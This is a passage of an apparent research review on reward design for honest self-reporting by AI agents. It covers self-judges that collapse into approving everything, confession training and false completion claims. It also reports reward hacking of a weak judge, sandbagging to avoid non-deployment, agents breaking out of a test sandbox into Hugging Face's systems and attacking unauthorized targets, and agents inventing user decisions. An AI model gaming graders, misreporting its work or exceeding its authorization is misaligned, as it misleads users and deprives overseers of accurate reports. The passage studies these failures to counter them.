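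A self-check loses its value if the model learns to approve everything. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. The same model judged whether each answer met each requirement, and its verdicts set the reward. On IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check such requirements, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps.

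Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" and give two causes. The model is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it tends to write. The same parameters also write and judge the answers, so training can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient, and the reward does not favor the first. When the original model served as a separate, fixed judge, it judged poorly and the score stayed at 73.8% after 200 steps. The score fell by a large amount when training could alter the judge.

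This drift makes checking less valuable to an agent. If an agent is 90% confident that it completed the task and faces a penalty of 1 for a false success claim, a perfect self-check is worth 0.1. A check that misses half of all failures is worth 0.05, which only just covers a cost of 0.05. A check that approves everything is worth nothing, and the agent misleads the user by reporting that it "checked the result."

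The researchers limited the collapse by also training the judge on labeled examples and on the model's recent answers, taking several votes on each requirement, and penalizing "yes" votes on answers that had failed overall. With these changes, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Separate, larger judges did better, at 84–85% after 500 steps.

A coding agent faces the same danger if its reward depends on passing tests it wrote or on its own judgment of the result. If hidden tests set the reward, the agent gains nothing by checking its work leniently, and a penalty for false claims lowers its reward when leniency leads to one.

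### What a penalty alone does to checking

No published experiment appears to have varied the penalty for a false completion claim and measured how many tests an agent runs, files it reads or tool calls it makes, though two studies come close.

Deng and colleagues' penalty for accepting a faulty program made their model more selective on both easy and hard problems. On the easy ones, every program it accepted was correct, up from 98%, but it accepted only 83% of the correct programs, down from 89%. They don't report whether the model ran more tests, so it may have just rejected more programs.

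Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, measured something closer to checking. Their agents answered questions by searching a large collection of Wikipedia passages, to which the researchers had added copies of a false claim. The copies filled the top search results, so an agent had to keep searching to reach the original source. These are the shares of runs that reached it, on questions that each agent could answer when there were no false copies:

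| Training | One false copy | Eight false copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 20% |
| Reward for correct answers | 72% | 31% |
| Penalty for wrong answers, with abstention allowed | 65% | 22% |

The agent trained with a penalty reached the source less often than the one trained without it. The comparison is imperfect because each row covers a different set of questions, but it fits the earlier point that a penalty can lead an agent to abstain instead of checking.

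Yang, Zeng and Li therefore added a bonus for retrieving the source, whatever the agent then answered. Answering and abstaining earn the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't change how confident the agent must be to answer. They also trained the agents first on demonstrations of how to search past the copies. With eight copies, the resulting agents switched to the false answer on about 30% of the questions they could otherwise answer, compared with 58–73% for the existing models and agents in the study.

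### Paying for the check or penalizing the claim

The two approaches reward different things, and an agent can game each of them:

| Rule | What earns more reward | How an agent can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for any check | Running something that counts as a check | Check every time, or repeat one command |
| Bonus for checks labeled useful | Checking on tasks where it used to help | Call the checker on cue and ignore the result |
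| Bonus for a proven failure | Finding a failure that the grader can reproduce | Report trivial failures, if they count |
| Larger penalty for unchecked errors | Checking before an uncertain verdict | Run a token check, then guess |
| Penalty for any false claim | Making fewer false claims | Admit failure without checking, or be vague |

A penalty gives the agent a reason to choose informative checks, because only those help it avoid false claims. A bonus for checking gives it no such reason, but can reinforce checking before the agent has learned what checks are for. Li and Shi, who combined a penalty with a bonus, add that the agent must be able to discover the rewarded action early in training, and that the action must be hard to fake.

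In the formulas, a bonus for checking reduces c. If running the tests has a cost of 0.05 to the agent, a bonus of 0.04 has the same effect as cutting that cost to 0.01. With a bonus of 0.06, the agent gains 0.01 from every run, useful or not, and has a reason to keep rerunning the tests. The developer should therefore keep the bonus below the cost of the check or give it only once per task.

### The missing experiment

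To test whether a penalty makes agents check their work, a researcher could train several copies of one coding agent on the same tasks, with penalties of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 for a false completion claim. Hidden tests would grade the work, admitting that the task is incomplete would earn no reward, and each test run would deduct 0.05, so that c is known. The agent should already run tests on some attempts before training, because otherwise there would be no checking to reinforce.

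In half of the runs, the agent would have no chance to make repairs after testing. The formula predicts that the agent will stop running tests in these runs if there is also no penalty. With a penalty of 1, it should skip tests only when it is more than 95% confident, and with a penalty of 5, only when it is more than 99% confident. In the other half, the agent could make repairs, which would show how much checking it does because of the prospect of repair alone.

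The main measurement would be the share of completion claims for which the agent ran tests after its last edit. The researcher would also count admissions made with and without testing, and rerun the agent's tests on deliberately broken versions of the code, since a test that still passes did not really check the code. If false claims became rarer but test runs did not become more common, the agent would have learned from the penalty to give up or hedge rather than to check its work.

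The training method could spoil the result. Yang, Zeng and Li found that under standard GRPO, a penalty of only 0.1 raised abstentions on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps, so the experiment should use a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Further runs at each penalty level could add a bonus of 0.04 for the first time the agent runs a test, to show whether rewarding checks has any effect that a larger penalty doesn't.

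## Experiments that reward honest self-reports

A binary reward gives an agent no reason to report a failure it finds. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took models that already tended to admit failure and measured how that tendency changed when training neither rewarded nor penalized it.

### The same training, twenty times

Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended with an honest report of failure. They then trained it for 300 steps with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They did this 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the sampling of answers.

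The trained models solved 34–49% of the test puzzles. Depending on the run, they admitted 26–90% of their failures, and the better solvers were no more or less likely to admit them. The starting model had admitted 68%. Ten of the 20 runs ended above that figure and ten below, so the reward let the admission rate drift in either direction rather than steadily pushing the models towards hiding failures.

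Other models and another task gave similar results:

| Model and task | Runs | Tasks solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown, reports requested in the prompt | 8 | 30–62% | 17–100% |

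The two larger models also varied more in how much they solved, so they are weaker evidence that admissions are especially unstable. The 32B model had seen no demonstrations of failure reports, and asking for reports in the prompt evidently didn't make them consistent either. But the instability isn't universal. Eight runs with PPO, a different training method, ended with admission rates of 67–81%, and in a few runs with Phi-4 the rate stayed high throughout.

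A model that doesn't admit a failure can either stop without comment or claim success. False success claims made up 9–28% of failures across the 1.5B runs and 2–59% across the 7B runs. In one example, the model reached the target of 10 with only three of the four numbers, wrote "Yes! Verify" and repeated the sum. It then submitted an expression equal to 15. A user who saw only the closing lines would have thought the model had checked its answer.

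### Why the runs came out so differently

To find out when the runs diverge, Feng and colleagues saved the full state of a run at step 150 and continued from it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later answers. The ten continuations ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%, the widest range in eight such tests. Four of the tests tracked admissions and four tracked a neutral phrase. In the other three admission tests, the ranges were 56–91%, 61–87% and 18–53%.

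Even rounding errors can change the final admission rate. The researchers split each training batch into smaller or larger pieces, which changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, but not the mathematics. The rate ranged from 19% to 85% across six ways of splitting the batch. Exact repeats of a run gave identical results.

The cause seems to be that training didn't make clear when the behavior should occur. In a control experiment, half of the demonstrations, chosen at random, began with "Thanks for the question". After reinforcement learning, the share of a model's answers containing the phrase ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, the model followed it perfectly in 19 of 20 runs. A developer who wants stable admissions should therefore demonstrate a clear rule for when to make them.

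Ordinary training also discourages admissions more directly. When a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, training discourages everything in a failed attempt, including an honest report at the end. Shielding the report from this effect raised admissions by 19 percentage points in a pilot with three pairs of runs. Three larger experiments found no clear effect on the average admission rate, and none showed that shielding made the runs more alike.

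Another test bears on whether an agent that checks its work will also report what it finds. Feng and colleagues cut off failed answers just after the last attempt and let the models continue. In the main set of runs, admissions rose from 71% to 76%, and inserting the paragraph break that had preceded reports in the demonstrations raised them to 83%. Telling the models that a verifier had found the attempt incorrect didn't consistently raise the rate further, but supplying the first two words of the report did. This suggests that an agent can see a failed test and not mention it because it has lost the habit of reporting, and that rewarding checks alone wouldn't be enough to make it report failures. However, a message from outside may not have the same effect as a failure the model discovers itself.

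### Holding the model near its starting behavior

Feng and colleagues reduced the drift with a KL anchor, the penalty for moving away from a model's original behavior that Che and colleagues had found too weak to reverse a collapse. They applied it only to failed attempts that gave an answer in the right format. For each token, or piece of text, the penalty is proportional to

e^r − r − 1,

where r is the logarithm of the starting model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The expression is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.3 when the starting model's is twice as high, and 6.7 when it is ten times as high. Small changes therefore cost little, while a model that has almost abandoned a phrase pays heavily when it does use it, which pushes the phrase's probability back up.

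In the 1.5B Countdown runs, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 19 percentage points to 9, and the models solved 6 points fewer puzzles. Part of the improvement came from slower learning, since ordinary runs that were stopped at a similar level of skill had a standard deviation of 14 points. On the shortest-path task, the spread fell by about 70%, but the models solved 8 points fewer tasks. With the 7B model, the spread fell from 28 points to 9, and the model solved 7 points more.

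A more consistent model isn't necessarily more honest. The anchored 1.5B models falsely claimed success in 18% of failures on average, the same rate as the others. At 7B, the share fell from 27% to 14%, and silent endings almost disappeared. The anchor preserves the model's initial reporting behavior, so a developer whose model admits two thirds of its failures should expect it to keep admitting roughly that share.

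The anchor's effect on the solve rate would matter less if the anchor could protect the report alone. Feng and colleagues tried applying it only to the text after the last attempt, and then only to the 16 tokens around the point where a report could begin. Neither made the runs detectably more alike, perhaps because each covered so little text. Anchoring only the failed reasoning worked about as well as anchoring the whole attempt, but lowered the solve rate by just as much.

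### When a reward for admissions comes too late

A developer could reward admissions of failure directly. In Countdown, Feng and colleagues found that this could create or restore failure reports as long as the model still wrote some, though they tried it with only one seed. In a programming task where a model had stopped writing failure reports altogether, rewarding accurate reports produced none.

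If the model never admits failure during training, the size of the reward for admitting it makes no difference, because there are no admissions to reinforce. A 300-step Countdown run samples 9,600 answers. If the model admits failure once in 1,000 answers, about ten admissions will earn the credit during the run. If it does so once in 100,000, there is about a 9% chance that any will. Admissions can become this rare in ordinary training. When Feng and colleagues continued three of the 1.5B runs to step 600, the admission rates ended at 4%, 0% and 0%.

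Admission credit should therefore be part of the reward from the start. A developer who adds it later may first need new demonstrations to get the model to make the reports again. The anchor can preserve some reports until then, but it doesn't make up for a bad reward. When the programming experiment rewarded the model for merely claiming that the tests had passed, its reports didn't reliably stay accurate, even with the anchor.

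### Confessions: a second output graded only for honesty

Credit for an admission competes with the reward for success. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that avoids this by separating the two rewards.

After the model answers, it receives a second request, for a confession. In the confession, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, analyzes whether its answer achieved it, and mentions any uncertainties or conflicts. A language-model judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps the reward for its original answer, even if it cheated to get it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of their crime.

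A model might learn to fool this judge too. Their answer is that honesty can pay even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model faces a programming task with a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more. In the confession, it could deny having cheated, and suppose this also works half the time. Confessing earns more whenever the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. With an acceptance rate of 90% for truthful reports, the average rewards are:

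| What the model does | Task reward | Confession reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and reports truthfully | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and confesses | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The honest report has to earn more on average than the unproven claim, which is the condition Bottman and Oblomkov tested. Barak and colleagues think confessions will usually meet it because telling the truth is the easiest option. A model that cheated on purpose can point to how it did so, and the judge then has to confirm only that fault instead of searching the whole answer for others. They expect blatant misbehavior to be the easiest to confess.

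The argument is weaker for subtle failures. If a judge accepts 95% of false denials because the fault is hard to find, even a 90% acceptance rate for honest confessions is too low to favor confessing. This could happen with a bug that appears only under heavy use, because the agent might suspect the bug without being able to demonstrate it.

### A judge that couldn't count

To test the argument, Barak and colleagues trained a model against a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, whether or not it was correct. In a letter from a chef who was trying tennis, for example, it labeled an 11-word opening sentence "(12)".

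As this trick spread, the judge became worse at recognizing answers with the wrong word counts. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end nearly 100% of them admitted the wrong counts. In the tennis example, the model confessed that it had annotated the sentences but hadn't met the word counts. Once the model had confessed to a wrong count, even this judge could confirm it.

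This is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit a judge in one output and be honest with the same judge in another. It doesn't show how much the confession reward contributed, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same task without it. The model could also find this failure by counting, whereas a coding agent often can't tell by rereading its patch whether the patch works.

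### Five kinds of confession

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training on tests that differed from the training tasks. Each test looked for a particular kind of bad behavior, and a separate judge sorted the confessions into five categories:

- The confession says that an objective failed because of the bad behavior.
- It mentions the behavior somewhere but doesn't connect it with a failed objective.
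- It says that the model is unsure whether the behavior occurred.
- It doesn't mention the behavior.
- It says that the behavior did not occur.

Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because most of those confessions were already correct. When it had behaved badly, more of the confessions reported a failed objective after training, and fewer reported uncertainty.

Results on one test appeared to get worse after training, with fewer confessions counted as full. The test measured sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the missed cases were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. That admission would be enough for a completion claim, since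 the user would know that the work was wrong, but not for a developer who wants to know whether a model is deceiving people on purpose.

The drop in "unsure" confessions could mean that the model became more honest, or only that it became more thorough. An untrained model that says it is unsure may not have examined its answer closely. If every confession in a group is already truthful and earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. To show that confession training corrects lies, researchers would have to start with a model that lies in its confessions, train it, and measure whether it still lies on unfamiliar tasks.

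It is also unclear whether the separate format matters. The training may make the model more truthful in general, in which case an ordinary follow-up question would work just as well. Or it may teach the model that the pressure to look successful doesn't apply in the confession. Asking the trained model the same question in both formats would help distinguish these possibilities. The second would be more valuable, because the confession might then stay honest even if later training made the main answer less honest.

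### What confessions do to the incentive to check

Suppose a coding agent is 90% confident in its bug fix and its main reward is binary. If it claims success without running the tests, it earns 0.9 on average. It can then truthfully confess that it didn't run them, and a judge that scores only honesty should give the confession full marks. Running the tests would lower the agent's reward by 0.05 without improving its score on either the task or the confession, unless it could repair a failure. Confessions can therefore show a user which claims the agent never checked, but they don't make checking worthwhile. Barak and colleagues write that confessions report misbehavior after it happens and don't prevent it.

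The judge could be stricter and give full marks only for a definite and correct verdict on whether the fix works. If it catches every mistaken verdict, running the tests raises the confession reward from 0.9 to 1, which is more than the 0.05 the agent loses by running them. If it catches only half, the gain is 0.05, which just offsets that loss, so the agent has no net reason to check. This works only if the agent can run the tests while it writes the confession, or if training lets the confession reward influence the earlier work. A strict judge would also penalize "I don't know whether this works", even when that is the most honest thing the agent can write.

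Confessions are least reliable for the failures that matter most here, those caused by confusion. Barak and colleagues found that models are less likely to confess to these than to deliberate misbehavior. An agent that mistakes a broken fix for a working one will report success in both its answer and its confession. But it can still report which commands it ran, so the confession should cover those as well as the result, as an itemized report would.

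If developers used confessions to find and penalize false claims, training would favor denial. Suppose that, in the table above, confessing to a cheat also forfeited the task reward. Cheating and confessing would then total 0.9, while cheating and denying it would total 1.0. A developer can still penalize false success claims in the main answer, provided the grader doesn't use the confession to find them. A large enough penalty then gives the agent a reason to run its tests, and confessing still carries no penalty.

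After training, a developer can act on a confession without changing what earned reward. For example, a coding tool could keep a task open whenever the agent confessed that it hadn't run the tests. The agent might still say in its main report that the bug was fixed, so the tool would have to show the user the confession alongside the report.

Unlike hidden tests, confession training doesn't require the judge to know the right answer, so a developer can use it on every kind of training task. It can also work for models that don't write out their reasoning. But a confession covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask, so it can miss unanticipated problems that a model's written reasoning might reveal.

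### Rewarding a report that the task is broken

Sometimes the honest report is that the task is impossible as set. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several causes, including that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to share their methods.

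OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. A model can now earn reward from these graders by pointing out that a task really is broken, by asking what the task means, or by halting when going on would be unsafe. The company gives no reward sizes or results for this change.

A flat credit for stopping would encourage agents to give up on impossible tasks, but also on difficult ones that they might have solved. Rewarding only correct reports that a task is broken reduces this problem. Suppose a solved task earns 1, a correct report earns 0.5, an incorrect report earns nothing, and the agent solves half of the solvable tasks. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the task is broken, reporting averages 0.3 and continuing averages 0.2. At 30%, reporting averages 0.15 and continuing averages 0.35, so the agent keeps working.

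OpenAI later built a test, based partly on the incident, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorization. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, attacked an unauthorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The two models also differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to the new graders. The test measured whether the models stayed within their authorization, which an agent can do while still falsely reporting that it finished.

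### Paying an agent to report a weak grader

A developer could also reward an agent for reporting that its grader is easy to cheat. Suppose an agent finds that the tests for its task accept any program that prints a certain word. One untested scheme would give the agent a reward of 1.1 for reporting the flaw, slightly more than the 1 it would get for passing the tests.

To prove that the tests are flawed, the agent would explain the trick and submit two programs that plainly fail the task and differ by only a few lines. Only the one with the trick would pass the tests. Several judge models would examine the report, and a person would then confirm it and repair the tests. If cheating always works, reporting earns the agent more on average only if the judges accept more than 91% of valid reports. With a reward of 1.5 for reporting, an acceptance rate of 67% would be enough.

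A larger reward also makes false reports more tempting. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a hard task whose tests are sound, and the judges wrongly accept 10% of false reports. A false report then earns an average of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for an honest attempt. If the agent is simply sent back to the task after a rejected report, reporting first and then trying earns an average of 0.155, so the agent would do well to report every task. Deducting more than about 0.12 for each rejected report would remove the temptation, but it would also discourage an agent that had found a real flaw and was unsure of convincing the judges.

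The scheme therefore needs safeguards against over-reporting. The developer can mix in tasks whose tests have withstood determined attempts to cheat, so that any report of a flaw in them is probably false. Some of these tasks should be very hard, because that is where a false report is most tempting. The developer need not penalize an agent for an occasional rejected report, but should penalize frequent ones. This is the same problem as auditing admissions, and the tests known to be sound serve as the audit.

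After rejecting a report, the developer can set the task again without the option to report. The judges would then check whether the new solution used the trick the agent described. If it did, the agent would receive a large penalty, so even an unconvincing report would make cheating easier to catch. The developer can also plant known flaws in some tests. Reporting a planted flaw would earn the usual reward, and passing a flawed test would trigger an inspection of how the agent passed.

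Even with these safeguards, the scheme rewards agents for looking for ways to cheat, and they might use that skill elsewhere. It also works only where the agent can demonstrate the problem. If a task has contradictory requirements, the agent can point to two tests that require different outputs for the same input. In Countdown, a program can try every way of combining the four numbers and confirm that none reaches the target. For most difficult software tasks, neither the agent nor the grader can prove that no solution exists, so the developer has to decide how much credit to give for a serious attempt that failed.

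## How often working agents misreport completion

Published estimates of how often working agents misreport their results range from about 2% of sessions to 80% of unfinished reviews. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the studies count, which also determines how many of the misleading reports a penalty would apply to.

### Reviews of files that agents never opened

The 80% comes from OverclaimBench, the file-review test in which Smyth and colleagues sorted incomplete reviews into false claims, undisclosed gaps and admissions. They ran twelve models on five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Nothing obstructed the agents, and the files for each task fit in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models.

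A file counted as opened if the agent's tool output contained at least one line found in no other file. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In another run on the same task, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap in its report.

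The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 77%. Users of the last group at least knew the review was incomplete, but a penalty that only turned false claims into admissions would leave the defects hidden. More reading would probably have exposed many of them, since agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the evidence and only 2% when they had not.

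These rates come from long, tedious tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

### What a penalty on explicit falsehoods would miss

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, but a third of the misleading ones contained no explicit claim of a full review. The share varies widely between models, as these six of the twelve show:

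| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claim of a full review | Undisclosed gap | Admission | Misleading reports without an explicit false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 62% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 87% |
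| All twelve models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 34% |

A penalty on explicit falsehoods would apply to all of Opus 5's misleading reports but only 8 of Grok-4.6's 62. Reports without explicit falsehoods could still leave a strong impression of thoroughness. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them.

A second experiment shows that explicit falsehoods can decline without reports becoming more candid. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models 600 times with a ban on subagents, helper agents that take on part of the work, and 600 times with an instruction to use them. With subagents, the models covered more files, and false claims of a full review fell from 207 to 98. But undisclosed gaps rose from 69 to 85, and admitted ones fell from 66 to 12. A developer who counted only explicit falsehoods would have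 seen a large improvement, even though a higher share of the incomplete reviews was misleading.

The line between a false claim and an undisclosed gap is also the hardest to draw. The model that classified the reports judged each incomplete review eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had claimed full coverage or just failed to mention the gap.

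A grader can't penalize everything a report leaves out, because reports are summaries. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. They found that the final report mentioned only about one in eleven of the agent's actions, whether or not the user later had to correct the work. A rule that treats an omission as a claim of completion therefore has to apply to the task's requirements, not the agent's individual actions.

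Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages omission for the same reason it encourages vague reports. They suggest testing a grader on an overstated, an accurate and an overly hedged report of the same work. The grader should give all three the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting.

### False success in simulated services

Advani defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the final state of the system it was working on. In the study, agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 attempts at tau2-bench's customer-service tasks. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's closing message and found that 36% were false successes, 44% were honest failures (such as handing the customer to a person), and the rest were ambiguous.

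False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked in place of checks on whether it had.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by setting. It was 45% on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani hypothesizes that an agent may be less likely to claim success falsely when the customer can see the result, but there were only 15 false successes in the telecom tasks.

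In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents finish by recording either success or failure in a database. Among the failed tasks for which agents recorded a status, they falsely recorded success in 76%. That figure excludes two agent designs that recorded success every time they finished. The models were also much older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

These percentages are all shares of failures, but a user who reads "done" needs to know how often that claim is false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. On tau2-bench, about 7% of success claims were false, assuming that every successful attempt ended with a success claim. In AppWorld, where the agents failed far more often, 71% of the recorded successes were false.

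### What happens in real coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied about 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, an AI research organization. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent in each session had oversold its work, meaning its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better verified than the record showed. In one case, an agent reported converting a set of tests, although it had deleted one that kept failing.

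Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own staff and systems, or about 1% overall. The rate of around 2% that it reports covers only the SWE-chat sessions. Including milder cases raises the rates to 34.7% for SWE-chat and 5.7% for Transluce's own sessions.

A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as putting untested code into live use. In one severe case, all sixteen of the user's answers to a planning tool came back blank, and the agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it, but the user could check that claim at a glance.

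Yang and colleagues looked more closely at what the false claims were about. They collected cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem, and sorted 339 claims into four categories. Some claims fit more than one:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69% | The agent said "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
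| Misreported observations | 13% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | The agent called a new version healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

Most of these claims reported success, so a penalty for false success claims would address the largest category. But many came with real work and evidence. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had passed 225 tests, so a grader that looked only for signs of testing would have accepted its claim.

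Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded activity. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool use but not the user's reading, testing or writing, so how much time users lost is unknown. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

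Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had inaccurately reported on its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of objections fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The growth was also not statistically significant when editor-based and command-line tools were analyzed separately.

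### Why the rates differ so much

The reported rate depends most clearly on how severe a misreport must be to count. Using the same judge on the same SWE-chat sessions, Transluce found overselling of any kind in 34.7% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of sampled reports, which is close to Transluce's higher figure. The two are not quite comparable, because Transluce counted sessions, while Yang and colleagues counted individual reports, including their technical explanations.

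The choice of denominator matters almost as much. Smyth and colleagues' 80% is a share of incomplete reviews, and the same misleading reports make up 55% of all their runs. Advani's 36% on tau2-bench is a share of failures, equivalent to 6% of all attempts. Tang and colleagues' 23% is a share of complaints, so it is a poor guide to how many sessions contain a false report.

Rates of misreporting also vary with the people and tasks studied. Transluce's judge found overselling six times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, but the study does not show whether the users, the models or the work caused the difference. OverclaimBench consists of tasks that encourage agents to stop early, whereas many ordinary coding requests are short.

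Each method of judging misses different cases. Checking a database can show that a refund never happened, but not that an agent misdescribed a successful one. Developers object only to problems they notice. Transluce found that its judges had more trouble with omissions than with active misbehavior, because finding an omission means checking the entire session. The studies of real sessions all relied at least partly on SWE-chat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate collections.

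### How many false claims a model judge catches

A penalty also depends on the detection rate d, which Advani's results suggest can be very low. When shown transcripts without the agent's closing message, the best of five judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated a random false success as more doubtful than a random true one only 64% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. With the closing message included, the figure fell to 58%.

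Confident closing words can also make a false claim of success look better than an admission of failure. When Advani compared failed attempts reported as successes with failed attempts reported honestly, the judges rated the honestly reported one as more likely to have failed in 70–82% of pairs.

A judge's detection rate, d, depends on how readily it flags a claim. When Sonnet 4.5 flagged the most doubtful 5%, 10% or 20% of attempts, it caught 6%, 13% or 25% of the false successes. At the 10% setting, d is about 0.13, and the share of flags that were correct implies that the judge also flagged about 8% of true successes. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for d runs from 0.08 to 0.17.

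A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany false success did much better than the judge, catching 72% while flagging 10% of attempts. Part of that advantage comes from the test sets. The precision figures imply that only about 7% of the claims in the program's set were false, compared with nearly half in the judge's. A judge that flags 10% of a set in which half the claims are false can catch at most about a fifth of them. But the program also wrongly flagged a smaller share of true successes, about 5%. An agent trained with this program as its grader could learn to avoid the phrases the program recognizes.

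Judges of real coding sessions had higher detection rates. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the judgments of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with their own reading of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle. The model rejected 26 of the 63 unsupported claims, so d was about 0.41, and it also rejected 7 of the 36 supported ones. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra complete reports and the records of the work behind them. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. Their FaithDetector, which tells the same model to check for the patterns they had found, caught 87%.

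### Putting observed values into the penalty formula

Agents succeeded in 82.5% of the tau2-bench attempts. Suppose that an agent is also 82.5% confident before it checks its work, that checking lowers its reward by 0.05, and that admitting failure earns nothing. With a detection rate of 0.13, checking beats an unchecked claim only if the penalty exceeds

(0.05/0.175 + 0.87)/0.13 ≈ 8.9.

The 8% of true successes that the judge wrongly flags put a ceiling on the penalty of about 10.7. Above that, the agent does better to report failure without checking. The next table keeps the agent the same and changes only the judge:

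| Judge | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Penalties that make checking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Advani | 13% | 8% | 8.9–10.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 41% | 19% | 2.1–3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, simple request, Yang and colleagues | 60% | 4% | 1.2–22 |
| FaithDetector, Yang and colleagues | 87% | 2% | 0.5–41 |

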